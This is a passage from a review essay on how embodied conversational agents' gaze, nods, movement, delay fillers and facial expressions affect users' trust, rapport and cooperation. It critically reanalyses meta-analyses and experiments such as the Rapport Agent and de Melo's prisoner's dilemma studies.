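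| Cue | Trust (*r*) | Effects | Social presence (*r*) | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.10 to 0.12 | 13 | 0.07 to 0.08 | 4 |
| Voice | 0.13 | 8 | 0.16 | 7 |
| Language | 0.22 | 7 | 0.12 | 5 |
| Movement | 0.20 to 0.31 | 8 | 0.24 to 0.30 | 4 |
| Facial cues, such as gaze and smiles | 0.17 to 0.28 | 6 | 0.69 | 1 |
| All cues, including touch | 0.14 to 0.17 | 44 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 25 |

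The results are given as ranges because some articles reported only that a cue had no significant effect, without giving its size. Xu and colleagues counted these effects as zero for the lower figure and left them out for the higher one, which makes the higher figure too optimistic.

Even the higher overall figure for trust, 0.17, is modest. With groups of equal size it corresponds to

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{0.34}{0.985} \approx 0.35$$

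Now pick one user at random from those who met the more human-like version and one from those who met the other. If trust scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the probability that the first user reports more trust is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx \Phi(0.24) \approx 0.60$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. So the cue wins about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if it did nothing. The 2.5% of variance that Yee and colleagues found gives 59%. Two teams who pooled largely different kinds of study, 16 years apart, arrived at almost the same overall effect.

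The evidence for differences between the cues is much weaker. Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should prioritise facial expressions, gaze and meaningful movement, but the experiments behind each row of the table support this less well than the table alone seems to.

### The experiments behind the averages

The figure of 0.69 for facial cues and social presence comes from a single comparison with 24 participants. It corresponds to a *d* of about 1.9, even larger than the politeness effect that Heyselaar could not replicate. The comparison tested a collaborative robot arm, the kind that works next to people in factories, with and without gaze. Gaze had no significant effect on trust in the same arm. In another comparison, the same researchers changed the arm's "appearance" by turning its gripper and mounting glasses on it. Xu and colleagues warn that one study is too few, but they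 still rank facial cues first.

That arm also accounts for most of the evidence on movement and social presence. Three of the four comparisons come from the same article. In the fourth, which had 110 participants, a humanoid robot called Alpha made either gestures or other movements, and the correlation was only 0.03. The 95% interval for movement contains zero both with the unreported result (−0.07 to 0.64) and without it (−0.03 to 0.74).

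There is better evidence that movement increases trust, but much of the average correlation depends on one experiment with 156 participants, in which a robot called TWENDY moved either smoothly or shakily. Without that experiment, the correlation falls from between 0.20 and 0.31 to between about 0.11 and 0.22. People may have distrusted the shaky robot because it looked broken, so the experiment is poor evidence that social cues such as nodding will make people trust an agent.

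The row for language has a similar problem. One of its seven effects, among the largest in the group, compares a robot that made errors with one that did not. Users have good reason to trust the error-free robot more, however human-like its sentences are.

The averages for appearance are low partly because they combine very different comparisons. For social presence, a human-like robot did far better than an animal-like one in a study with 35 participants, while a stick figure did far worse than plain text in a study with 48. Together with two weaker results these produce an average of about 0.07, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.51. For trust, about 40% of the weight belongs to two correlations between an agent's body size and how ethical people thought it was. Neither average is a good estimate of what a user gains from seeing a face, and a low one doesn't show that appearance is unimportant.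 (Xu and colleagues suggest several other reasons, including the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that almost-human figures put people off.)

Not all of the facial cues concern behaviour, either. One of the six effects on trust comes from comparing a telepresence robot that had a face with one that had none, so it measures what adding a face does. Removing this effect barely changes the average, but including it blurs the distinction that the ranking is supposed to draw.

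Xu and colleagues tested whether the cues differ significantly from each other. Facial cues increased trust significantly more than appearance did only when studies with unreported null results were left out. The tests also pool everyone who took part in studies of a given cue into one sample, without accounting for differences between the studies. For movement and social presence, about 88% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. A fair test would account for this variation, and would be much less likely to find that one cue outperforms another.

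### From robots to agents on a screen

Xu and colleagues use "social robot" broadly enough to include chatbots, voice assistants and virtual figures, but all eight of their movement effects on trust come from physical robots. Only one of the six facial-cue effects comes from an embodied conversational agent on a screen, which either smiled or kept a neutral expression. The correlation was 0.16 with 88 participants, and the interval of about −0.05 to 0.35 includes zero. The meta-analysis therefore contains only one experiment on whether a facial cue increases trust in a talking face on a screen, the product that companies now sell, and its result is inconclusive.

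The rest are robots, which may matter for trust. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues pooled 34 studies and found no significant difference between robots in the same room and robots that people met in some other form, in how human-like or socially present they seemed or how engaged people were. This would make it more acceptable to combine results for robots and on-screen agents. But Xu and colleagues found that social cues increased trust more when the robot was physically present. Both findings can be true, since a robot on a screen may seem just as present on average while its gestures do less to increase trust. If so, the average effects on trust are too high for on-screen agents.

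Text chatbots also need separate treatment, because they can give social cues without a body. *The effects of human-like social cues on … text-based conversational agents* (Klein, 2025) is a meta-analysis of these chatbots alone, so it avoids mixing a chatbot's choice of words with a robot's arm movements. In Xu's data, the only chatbot experiment on language and social presence found a correlation of 0.08 among 175 people. That is about the same as the average for appearance, and improving the wording costs a company much less than adding a face.

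Both of Xu's meta-analyses use self-reported outcomes. The researchers excluded five articles because the outcomes were behavioural, such as how people divided resources. A correlation of 0.17 with trust therefore means higher trust ratings, and does not measure whether users followed the agent's advice.

### Keeping the face and changing its behaviour

Yee and colleagues found that adding an agent matters more than animating it realistically, whereas Xu's averages are higher for movement than for appearance. The findings seem to conflict mostly because they rest on different comparisons. Yee's studies of adding an agent compare a face with no face, while Xu's studies of appearance mostly compare one body with another, such as a human-like robot with a mechanical one. Having a face may well matter more than how it moves, and how it moves may matter more than exactly what it looks like.

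The effects of appearance and behaviour may not simply add together. Bailenson, Swinth and colleagues varied both in virtual figures and found that each changed the effect of the other. Social presence, the sense of being with someone, was weakest when the realism of the two was badly mismatched. Making a face more realistic may therefore reduce social presence unless the behaviour improves as well.

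Seeing an agent's body can make users dislike behaviour they would otherwise like. Bickmore and Cassell had people talk to REA, an animated estate agent, either on screen or by telephone, with or without small talk. Foster recounts that people on the telephone preferred the version with small talk, but those who could see REA preferred the version without it. Bickmore and Cassell suspected that her body language had accidentally made her seem unfriendly.

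The clearest evidence on behaviour comes from experiments that keep the same face and switch its movements on or off. COMIC, a system for designing bathrooms, had a talking head that looked at objects as it described them, looked thoughtful while the system processed a request and looked confused when the system could not interpret one. A "zombie" version moved only its lips. The expressive head drew more glances and made the system's slow responses less noticeable, but its users remembered less of what they had heard.

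Mel, a robot penguin that demonstrated research prototypes to visitors, had similarly mixed effects. When it moved its head and body, visitors stayed longer and looked back at it more often than when it moved only its beak to speak. Yet they rated the beak-only version as more reliable. Foster concludes that appropriate nonverbal behaviour improved the interaction in almost all the studies she surveyed. That is too generous if the aim is to make people remember information or trust its source, because Mel and COMIC held attention better when they moved but each did worse in another respect.

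An agent's behaviour can also affect people who watch it but not people who use it. Rehm and André made the agent Greta review films with either a genuine-looking smile or a smile that masked disgust. Viewers judged the second version less trustworthy and less credible, although the speech was the same. But when people played a dice game against Greta in which lying was part of the rules, the deceptive expressions made no difference. Players caught about 73% of her lies either way, and accused her of lying 54% of the time when she was telling the truth. Rehm and André think the players were concentrating on the game. Experiments that ask people to rate a video of an agent may therefore overestimate how much its expressions affect users.

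Most of these experiments lasted a single session, but people used FitTrack, an exercise adviser, daily for a month. One version made small talk, joked, showed empathy and treated the user as a friend, while the other did none of this. People liked and trusted the friendlier version more, but its words differed as well as its manner, so face and gesture alone do not explain the preference. Both groups increased their physical activity more than people who had no adviser, but users of the friendlier version did not exercise significantly more than users of the plain one.

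## Gaze, nods and the impression of being listened to

Two people in conversation usually leave only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds between turns. That is too short to plan a sentence, so listeners must predict when the speaker will finish. The speaker's words, intonation, gaze, and head and hand movements help them do this.

Speakers often look away while they plan what to say and then back at the listener, like the woman in Cassell's recording. Someone who pauses while looking away probably wants to keep the turn, whereas someone who pauses while looking at the listener is offering it. The listener often looks away too when starting to speak. People don't always follow these habits. Ehret, Bönsch and colleagues, who built them into virtual agents in *Who's next?* (2023), cite recordings of meetings in which the next speaker looked at the current one in only about 62% of handovers. People also tend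 to hold a gesture through a pause if they want to go on talking, and to drop their hands before the last word if they are finishing.

Listeners give backchannels, such as nods and murmurs, to show that they are following. Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026), in *TANDE*, analysed recorded conversations in English and found that adults aged 18 to 25 gave about eight backchannels for every minute their partner spoke. Listeners can also nod to endorse the speaker's feelings about a story, while they murmur mostly to acknowledge that the story is still going on.

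### Ten seconds with an agent

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's video agent to move an appointment. The table compares two versions of the agent over ten seconds. Both nod twice and look away once, but only one does so at the right moments.

| Seconds | Patient | Well-timed agent | Badly timed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2.5 | Says that she needs to move her appointment | Looks at her | Looks at her and nods in the middle of a word |
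| 2.5–4 | Stops and looks up at the ceiling to think | Nods once and waits | Starts to reply, then breaks off when she continues |
| 4–6.5 | Explains that her sister arrives on Thursday, and looks back at the agent | Keeps looking at her | Looks away as she finishes |
| 6.5–9 | Waits for an answer | After 0.3 seconds looks away and begins to answer, then looks back at her while offering Friday | Stares at her in silence, and nods |
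| 9–10 | Accepts Friday, or starts to repeat her request | Nods as she accepts | Offers Friday while she is talking |

An agent with good timing nods at the end of a patient's phrase to show that it has heard her, without taking the turn to speak. If she is looking at the ceiling, a sign that she has more to say, the agent waits. It glances away as it starts to answer, which shows that it has taken the turn, and looks back at her to return it.

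The other agent nods before she has said what she wants, so the nod acknowledges nothing. It treats her pause as the end of her turn and interrupts. It then looks away when she looks to it for an answer, and she can't tell from its silent stare whether it heard her. She starts to repeat everything, although both agents have the same face and make the same movements.

### Managing the conversation or showing emotion

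Users who have to repeat themselves are a sign of a badly managed conversation. Thorisson and Cassell (1996), in *Why Put an Agent in a Human Body*, counted these repetitions in an experiment on whether an agent gains more from envelope feedback, which manages the conversation, or from emotional expressions. Twelve people each talked to three animated characters that answered questions about the solar system and showed planets on a large screen. All three gave the same kind of spoken answers at the same speed, but their other behaviour differed:

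- **Content only.** The character answered and did nothing more.
- **Emotion.** It also smiled occasionally after completing a request, and looked puzzled when it could not interpret one.
- **Envelope feedback.** It looked at the user or the screen at the right times, showed when it was taking the turn, pointed at planets and moved its hands in rhythm with its speech. It also blinked, and drummed its fingers when its hand was at rest.

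People found the character with envelope feedback easier to talk to, and their conversations with it were more efficient. The emotional character did not do detectably better than the one that only answered. In the full paper, *The Power of a Nod and a Glance*, Cassell and Thorisson (1999) also scored videotapes for hesitation and frustration, and concluded that envelope feedback plays a crucial part in dialogue. Users rated the characters that gave this feedback as very lifelike.

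The evidence that envelope feedback helps is more convincing than the evidence that emotional expressions make no difference. Thorisson and Cassell predicted that emotional expressions would have no significant effect and counted the prediction as confirmed, but an experiment with twelve people cannot confirm that an effect is absent. Even when every participant meets every character, a sample of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 0.9 standard deviations of the participants' difference scores.

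One of the two characters moved almost constantly and the other smiled now and then, so users may have responded to the amount of movement rather than its function. Pointing at a planet also helps the user find it, which goes beyond managing the conversation.

In *Establishing Rapport with Conversational Agents*, a master's thesis from Singapore, Wong (2012) objected that two expressions were too few to test emotional feedback, and that looking up planets was a practical task rather than a social one. In his own experiment, 36 students retold a funny Tom and Jerry cartoon to an animated head. They thought it showed another student's expressions, but a hidden operator controlled it. For some students, the face smiled by default and laughed, smiled or looked surprised along with the story. For the others, it frowned by default and looked sad or puzzled, or did not respond.

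Students who saw the fitting expressions were significantly more likely to feel understood. About a third of them felt a connection with the listener, compared with none of those who saw the unsuitable ones. The thesis also reports that students talked significantly longer to the face with unsuitable expressions (a median of 108 seconds against 67), but the *p*-value it gives is 0.099, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

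Wong meant to keep envelope feedback constant and change only the emotion. However, the face with unsuitable expressions missed about half of the opportunities to respond, so those students got less feedback as well as the wrong kind. Either difference could have made them feel less understood. Even so, the result makes it risky to conclude from twelve people asking about planets that expressions add nothing, particularly when a user is telling a story that calls for a reaction.

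Wong's operator tried to react within about a second, because earlier research had put the appropriate delay for a listener's signal at 0.56 to 2 seconds. The cascades that Mazumdar and colleagues tested were too slow to respond within that time.

### Nodding at the right moment

Wong borrowed his procedure from Jonathan Gratch and his colleagues at the University of Southern California, who had built agents that listen without speaking. Their first version, the Listening Agent, followed six rules:

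| What the speaker does | How the agent responds |
|---|---|
| Lowers the pitch of their voice | Nods |
| Speaks more loudly | Nods |
| Hesitates or stumbles over words | Shifts its posture or gaze |
| Shifts posture | Copies the shift |
| Looks away | Looks away too |
| Nods or shakes their head | Copies the movement |

None of the rules depends on what the speaker's words mean. People often lower their pitch towards the end of a phrase, where a human listener might nod, so the software can use the drop in pitch to time a plausible nod without recognising any words. The last three rules make the software mimic the speaker, as people also do without noticing when they get on well.

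Because the Listening Agent always gave the same response to the same trigger, it soon became repetitive. Its successor, the Rapport Agent, varied its responses according to chance and context. For example, if the speaker's voice signalled an opening for a backchannel while the agent was looking straight ahead, the agent might nod with a probability of 0.6 or look up with a probability of 0.2.

In *Virtual Rapport* (2006), Gratch, Okhmatovskaia and colleagues asked employees of their institute to retell a Sylvester and Tweety cartoon to a virtual figure. The researchers falsely told them that the figure reproduced a human listener's movements. The Rapport Agent controlled the figure for 16 of the 28 people whose results were analysed. For the other 12, the figure turned its head and shifted its posture at random times, and never nodded.

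People talked to the responsive figure for almost twice as long, a median of 189 seconds compared with 99. They also stumbled or said "um" less often, 0.13 times a second compared with 0.21. Some asked it whether it had got the story so far and continued only after it nodded. Yet only about 30% of the people who talked to the responsive figure felt a connection with it, and several complained that its nods came at the wrong moment or distracted them. The two groups did not differ significantly in whether they felt connected or understood.

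Two people who had met the unresponsive figure said they kept their story short because the listener seemed uninterested. The figure had no expression or movement for boredom, so they must have inferred boredom from its lack of response. An agent that does nothing while the user talks can therefore give a bad impression.

The unresponsive figure lacked the Rapport Agent's nods, and its other movements were badly timed. *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents* (Gratch, Wang and colleagues, 2007) separated these two differences in an experiment with 131 people. Some told their story to the Rapport Agent, and others to a figure that replayed feedback recorded for a different speaker. This figure still made a listener's movements, but they were unrelated to what the current speaker was doing.

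According to Wong's summary, people who received the replayed feedback stumbled more and used more fillers such as "um". The researchers concluded that the contingency of feedback matters, not only its amount. This experiment is better evidence for the importance of timing than the 2006 one, because both of its figures gave a listener's feedback.

The other participants told their story either to a person face to face or to a figure that copied a real listener's head and body movements. The Rapport Agent created as much rapport as the person did, and the figure created the least, even though the listener controlling it was following the story and the Rapport Agent had no access to the story's meaning. Perhaps the figure lost much of what the listener was expressing because it did not show their face.

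How long people talk is a poor measure of rapport on its own, however. In the 2006 experiment people said more to the responsive figure, but in the 2007 experiment they said more to the one that replayed its feedback. Gratch and his colleagues had already noted that good feedback could have either effect. It can encourage a storyteller to add detail, but it can also show that the listener has understood, so the speaker can stop explaining. The results on fluency are easier to interpret, because people stumbled less in both experiments when the feedback was contingent.

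### Looking at the user and looking away

People do not seem to judge attention simply by the amount of eye contact. In *Don't Just Stare at Me!*, Wang and Gratch (2010) tested this with 144 people, who again believed they were telling a story to another participant's avatar. One version of the avatar responded to their voice and movements, one stared at them continuously, and one looked around the room, only occasionally glancing at them. According to Wong, people felt the most rapport with the responsive version. They felt about as little rapport with the staring version as with the one that looked around the room, and found both more distracting than the responsive one.

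The experiment shows that constant eye contact is not enough to create rapport and may be no better than hardly looking at the user. It does not show that staring is harmful in itself, because the responsive version also nodded and copied posture.

Andrist, Mutlu and Gleicher (2013), in *Conversational Gaze Aversion for Virtual Agents*, studied when an agent should look away. They timed people's glances away in videos of pairs talking and gave agents the same timings. Looking away helps people manage whose turn it is to speak and shows that they are working out what to say. It also makes a conversation less intimate, which can be a relief when the subject is personal.

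Agents with well-timed glances away seemed to be thinking, kept the turn more successfully and led people to disclose more, according to *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026). They did better than agents that stared and agents that looked away at the wrong times. The second comparison is more useful here because those agents looked away too. *Conversational Gaze Aversion for Humanlike Robots* (Andrist, Tan and colleagues, 2014) applied the timings to robots, which could achieve some of the same effects.

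People are not good at telling which of these cues they use. Ehret and colleagues asked participants to take turns with a virtual agent reading a story aloud in German. Participants could not see the agent's text, so they had to judge from its behaviour when to start speaking. The agent had three ways to signal what it would do next: its gaze, audible breathing, and gestures that it held through a pause when it was going to continue. In different rounds it used one of these cues, all three or none. When gestures were not a cue, the agent still held about as many, but through randomly chosen pauses.

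The 31 people who completed the experiment had a clearer sense of when to speak if the agent held its gestures at the right pauses. Gaze alone made no significant difference to clarity. But when asked which cues they had noticed, 81% of participants chose gaze and only 52% chose gestures. And 61% reported changes in the agent's intonation, which the researchers had not altered.

Gaze may still have helped. People started speaking too early 21 times when the agent gave no cues and twice when it used gaze, but the difference between the versions was not statistically significant. The agent's glances away also often landed close to the participant's face, which would have made them hard to recognise.

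In another part of the experiment, the same people only listened while two agents took turns telling a story. None of the cues made these agents seem more human-like or socially present. The signals used to manage a conversation may make little difference to people who aren't taking part in it.

### Filling the wait for a reply

An agent that runs on a language model may take several seconds to answer, and if it stands still meanwhile, it looks the same as one that has not heard the user. Designers can add a delay filler, such as an "um", a glance away or a progress bar.

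In *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), Gonzales, Kalamkar and colleagues had 24 people interview virtual job candidates in virtual reality. The candidates gave scripted answers after two, four or eight seconds. While the interviewer waited, one of the four candidates sat idle, and another looked away and gestured as if thinking, with an occasional "hmm". The other two showed a progress bar, one on a badge and the other in a thought bubble.

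Every candidate had the same mix of waiting times, but people rated the response time as much more appropriate when the candidate seemed to be thinking, with an average of 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for the idle candidate and about 4.4 for those with progress bars. Sixteen of the 24 people preferred the thinking behaviour. It also kept their attention on the candidate. They were looking at its face when the answer began for 8.3 questions out of ten, compared with 6.3 when it was idle. But the thinking behaviour did not significantly increase ratings of the candidate's intelligence, competence or likeability.

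Some participants were unsure whether the idle candidate had registered their question. This may explain much of the benefit of thinking behaviour, which at least shows that something has happened. A progress bar also does this and shows how long the wait will be, but people looked at it instead of the face, and several felt it spoiled the illusion of talking to someone.

Arora and colleagues tried similar fillers with a live language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took about two seconds to reply. Eighteen people met an avatar in a virtual café and had to find out about his life. While they waited for him to reply, he tapped his fingers or folded his arms and looked around, said something like "hmm" or "let me see", had a loading symbol over his head, or did nothing.

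Participants rated the agent as most lifelike when he used the gestures (4.2 on a five-point scale), followed by doing nothing (3.7), the spoken fillers (3.4) and the loading symbol (3.4). The software picked the spoken fillers at random, so they sometimes clashed with the mood of the conversation. After correction for the number of comparisons, the gestures scored significantly higher than the fillers and the symbol, but not than doing nothing. With a sample this small, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. It is also possible that a two-second wait hardly needs filling, whereas an eight-second wait does.

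When an agent's behaviour fills a delay, a user can tell that a reply is probably coming, but not whether the system has interpreted the question correctly. Gonzales's candidates had nothing to think about, because the researchers had written their answers beforehand.

### When the agent can also answer

People telling a story to Gratch's Rapport Agent could judge its attention only by its movements. Users of today's agents can also judge it by the agents' replies, so nods may matter less to them.

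Gedeus and colleagues tested this with an avatar called TANDE, which used the language model GPT-4o-mini to talk about stressful experiences. Thirty-six people aged 18 to 25 each met three versions. One stood still and looked at them while they talked, one nodded, and one nodded and said "mhm". The nods and "mhm"s came about every seven seconds while the user was speaking, with some random variation, and their timing did not depend on what the user was saying.

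Ratings of rapport, empathy and engagement did not differ significantly between the versions. The sample was small, but the researchers had calculated that 22 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect their pilot study suggested, which was between small and medium (Cohen's *f* of 0.16, where 0.1 is small and 0.25 medium). The null result is therefore reasonable evidence that these backchannels did not have a large effect on the ratings.

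Fourteen people liked the nodding version best, 12 the still one and eight the one that nodded and said "mhm", while two noticed no difference. Twenty-five people commented positively on the nods, and one praised the avatar because it "nodded during key emotional moments as I spoke", though the nods can only have matched those moments by chance. A user who is already inclined to feel heard may remember the nods that fit and overlook the rest.

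The murmurs were less popular. Thirteen people appreciated them, but 15 disliked them or had mixed feelings, often because the murmurs interrupted or sounded unnatural. A badly timed sound is harder to ignore than a badly timed nod, and the murmurs were as loud as the avatar's normal speech. One participant objected that the murmuring "wasn't honest feedback". Better timing would not resolve that objection, because it was about the avatar pretending to listen.

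Gedeus and colleagues suggest that the avatar's replies were already supportive enough for backchannels to add little. Gratch's experiment with replayed feedback suggests another explanation, that nods do little when they are unrelated to what the user is doing. TANDE had no version whose nods responded to the user, so the study cannot show which explanation is right. The nodding versions also gestured while they talked, and some of those who preferred the still avatar may have disliked those gestures rather than the nods.

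In *Listening and Mirroring*, Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026) varied the replies as well as the movements. Twenty people each had four short conversations with a VR counsellor that also ran on a small version of GPT-4o. In two, the counsellor picked up details from what the person had said, acknowledged their feelings and offered reassurance. In the other two, it was neutral and professional. It also copied the person's smiles, lowered brows, head tilts and slouching in one conversation of each kind.

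The attuned replies raised the average empathy score from 44.4 to 51.3, a significant difference. Mimicry raised it only from 46.5 to 49.2, which could be chance (*p* = 0.27). One participant felt "seen" because the counsellor had repeated specific words from their answer. The counsellor also seemed more human with mimicry, but this effect fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.052).

The study was a weak test of mimicry. With 20 participants, Gomez and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect. The counsellor could copy only what people did, and some hardly smiled, tilted their head or slouched. It also reacted two to four seconds late, a delay similar to those in earlier mimicry studies. In one of these, from 2005, Bailenson and Yee found that an agent was more persuasive when it copied people's head movements. Later VR experiments have not always found such benefits.

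The attuned replies also differed from the neutral ones in more than understanding. They were warmer as well as more specific, so people may have scored the counsellor higher only because it was kind. Researchers could separate the effects of warmth and understanding by comparing a warm reply that gets the user's story wrong with a plain one that gets it right.

Good replies did not make up for bad timing, either. Participants complained that the counsellor started talking while they paused to think, and some took this as a sign that it had not registered their answer. It had a transcript of what they had said up to that point and may have processed it correctly, but people who are cut off have good reason to doubt that the other party is listening.

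Users therefore seem to judge whether an agent is paying attention by the best evidence they have. When the agent only listens, that evidence is whether its nods and glances fit what the user is doing. When it also answers, what it says probably counts for more, as long as it lets the user finish. The amount of eye contact appears to matter least, since people felt no more rapport with an agent that stared at them than with one that ignored them.

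Participants' beliefs about the agent could also explain this pattern. Gratch's participants believed a person was behind the figure, whereas Gedeus's and Gomez's knew they were talking to an AI. A person's nod suggests that they have understood, but people may not read a machine's nod that way, however well timed it is. Testing this would require an agent that everyone knows is a machine, with contingent nods for some users and replayed nods for others, and both specific and generic replies in each group.

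## Facial expressions and what users infer from them

Thorisson and Cassell found no detectable benefit from an agent's emotional expressions, but their users were looking up information about planets and had little reason to care how the agent felt. Expressions should matter more when the agent's next decision affects the user.

Suppose a woman is selling her bicycle to an agent that buys for a dealer. She asks for £200, and the agent smiles. The smile can affect her in three ways:

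- **Mood.** She smiles back, feels more cheerful and becomes more generous.
- **Warmth.** She takes the agent to be friendly and trusts it more.
- **Information.** She concludes that the agent expected to pay more than £200, and raises her price.

A smile can do all of these at once. But a smile that works through mood or warmth should help the agent whatever has just happened, while one that works through information should help the agent after some events and hurt it after others, as it does when she raises her price.

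### Mood and warmth

Moods are thought to spread because people copy each other's expressions without noticing, and moving their own faces then produces some of the feeling. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), older people smiled at a robot about as often as at a human stranger. Software classed 14 participants as happy for more than half of their conversation with the robot and 13 for more than half of their conversation with the person.

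However, smiling back is weak evidence that a mood has spread, because people also smile to be polite. The software also measured mood unreliably, often detecting sadness or disgust when people were only concentrating on a question.

There is some evidence that a smile makes strangers seem trustworthy. *The value of a smile* (2001) reports an experiment in which people played a game with strangers whose photographs they had seen. People cooperated somewhat more with partners who smiled. A broader impression of how cooperative a partner was predicted cooperation slightly better, and smiling only partly explained that impression.

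An agent's face can affect how trustworthy the agent seems even without an expression. For *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (2025), researchers projected eight faces onto a robot's head, varying only the size and shape of the eyes and the thickness of the eyebrows. The average trustworthiness rating ranged from 3.33 for small, narrow eyes with thick eyebrows to 4.55 for small, round eyes with thin ones, a difference of more than one standard deviation.

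### Working out what an agent wants

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which players have good reason to work out each other's intentions. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) used a version in which each player gets 5 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the other player gets 2. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

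De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2014), in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, proposed that players use expressions to infer each other's goals. They started from appraisal theories, which hold that people's emotions depend on how they judge an event against their goals. People feel joy if the event serves their goals and sadness if it gets in the way. If it gets in the way and they blame someone else, they feel anger. If they blame themselves, they feel regret. An observer who knows the event and sees the emotion can work backwards to the goals, which the researchers call reverse appraisal:

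$$\text{event} + \text{goals} \rightarrow \text{emotion} \qquad\qquad \text{event} + \text{emotion} \rightarrow \text{goals}$$

If you and Ethan, the virtual agent in the experiments, both cooperate in a round, you each get 5 points. Suppose Ethan then smiles. He could have had 7 points by defecting, but he seems pleased with 5 each, so he probably wants to cooperate and will do so again.

Now suppose you cooperate and Ethan defects. He gets 7 points, you get 2, and he gives the same smile. This time he seems pleased with a result that benefited him and hurt you, so he will probably defect again. If he had shown regret instead, you might have concluded that he made a mistake and would cooperate next time.

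De Melo and colleagues asked 926 people online to imagine such a round and rate from 1 to 7 how likely Ethan was to cooperate in the next one. Ethan reacted with a facial expression, with words such as "I like this outcome", with both, or not at all. Each average rating comes from about 60 people.

| Outcome and Ethan's reaction | Face | Words | Both | No reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, and he is pleased | 4.93 | 4.68 | 4.50 | 3.70 |
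| Both cooperated, and he regrets it | 2.90 | 2.44 | 2.65 | 3.98 |
| He exploited the player, and is pleased | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.86 | 2.91 |
| He exploited the player, and regrets it | 4.63 | 5.02 | 5.16 | 3.21 |

A smile after mutual cooperation raised expectations by 1.2 points. After exploitation, the same smile lowered them slightly but not significantly, from 2.91 with no reaction to 2.67, so only part of the predicted reversal appeared. Regret clearly lowered expectations after mutual cooperation and raised them after exploitation.

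Why did the gloating smile make so little difference? Players may simply have assumed that anyone who exploits them is pleased about it. A short calculation shows how this could happen. Bayes' rule gives the odds that Ethan wants to cooperate:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{expression} \mid \text{wants to cooperate})}{P(\text{expression} \mid \text{wants to exploit})}$$

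The following numbers are invented. After mutual cooperation, a player thinks there is a 50% chance that Ethan wants to cooperate. If a cooperative partner is four times as likely to smile as an exploitative one, a smile raises the chance to 80%. After Ethan exploits the player, the player puts the chance at 20%. If an exploitative partner is now four times as likely to smile as a cooperative one, a smile lowers the chance to about 6%. If a cooperative partner is four times as likely to show regret, regret raises it from 20% to 50%. Regret changes the estimate by 30 points and the smile by only 14 because the estimate was already low.

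The experiment could easily have missed a drop of that size, because its 95% interval for the effect of the gloating smile runs from about −0.9 to 0.4 points. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* develops this kind of calculation into a full model of how people combine a partner's choices and expressions.

### Do players reason like this during a game?

In another of the experiments, 40 people played 25 rounds with Ethan. For some, he smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting them, and for the others he did the opposite. People cooperated in 45% of rounds with the first version and 24% with the second. The 95% interval for the difference is wide, from about 2 to 40 percentage points. The experiment also had no version that showed no emotion, so it can't show whether the first version encouraged cooperation or the second discouraged it.

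Both versions of Ethan defected in the first round and then copied the player's previous move. Players therefore could not predict his next move from his expressions, and those who defected because he seemed competitive gave up points, since both versions would have repaid their cooperation.

The result is hard to explain if smiles simply spread a good mood or signal warmth, but it doesn't prove that players were inferring Ethan's goals. A player whose opponent cheats them and then smiles may retaliate out of anger, without thinking about the next round.

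To test the reasoning itself, de Melo and colleagues had 145 students play 15 rounds and asked how pleasant the outcome was for Ethan and whom he blamed for it. The answers statistically accounted for the effects of his expressions on the students' next move, except when he smiled after exploiting them. The researchers took this kind of result as evidence against explanations based on players' own emotions. But they didn't measure those emotions, and asking about Ethan's feelings just before a decision may have prompted students to consider them.

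Two larger experiments again used imagined rounds. In one, 1,256 people saw Ethan react to one of the four possible outcomes with joy, anger, sadness, regret or a neutral face. Averaged over the outcomes, his expression had no significant effect on how much cooperation people expected, but its effect depended on the outcome. In the other, 426 people read sentences such as "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it" instead of seeing expressions, and their expectations followed much the same pattern.

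This is good evidence that people can infer goals from expressions, at least when they know the rules of the game and have time to think. It is weaker evidence that an agent needs a face to convey its goals, because a sentence worked about as well, and adding the face to the sentence changed little.

### The timing of a smile

People also judge a smile by how it unfolds. It grows during the onset, stays at full strength during the apex and fades during the offset. Posed smiles tend to appear and disappear faster than smiles of real enjoyment. Krumhuber, Manstead and colleagues (2007), in *Facial Dynamics as Indicators of Trustworthiness and Cooperative Behavior*, used this difference to make two smiles for video clips of three women. They animated only the mouth, and both smiles lasted 4.8 seconds:

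| Smile | Onset | Apex | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic-looking | 0.8 s | 1.9 s | 2.1 s |
| Fake-looking | 0.4 s | 4.0 s | 0.4 s |

In the first experiment, 48 female students watched three women, one with an authentic-looking smile, one with a fake-looking smile and one with a neutral expression, then chose one of them as a partner for a trust game. About 60% chose the woman with the authentic-looking smile, 33% the one with the fake-looking smile and 6% the one who did not smile.

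In the second, 90 students played for real money with a partner they had not chosen. Each student could keep £1 or pass the decision to her. She could then end the game, which left the student with 80p, or pass the decision back so that both could get £1.20. Of the students whose partner had the authentic-looking smile, 93% trusted her with the decision, compared with 63% for the fake-looking smile and 30% for the neutral face.

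Even the fake-looking smile therefore did 33 percentage points better than no smile, and the slower timing added another 30. Both figures are imprecise because each group had only 30 students, but both differences are large.

Ratings of the partner's trustworthiness statistically explained the effect on cooperation, but ratings of her likeability did not. This suggests that students used the smile to judge her intentions and did not cooperate merely because they liked her. The setting may partly explain the low trust in the neutral face. Students believed the clip showed her being asked how she would play, when people usually smile to make a good impression.

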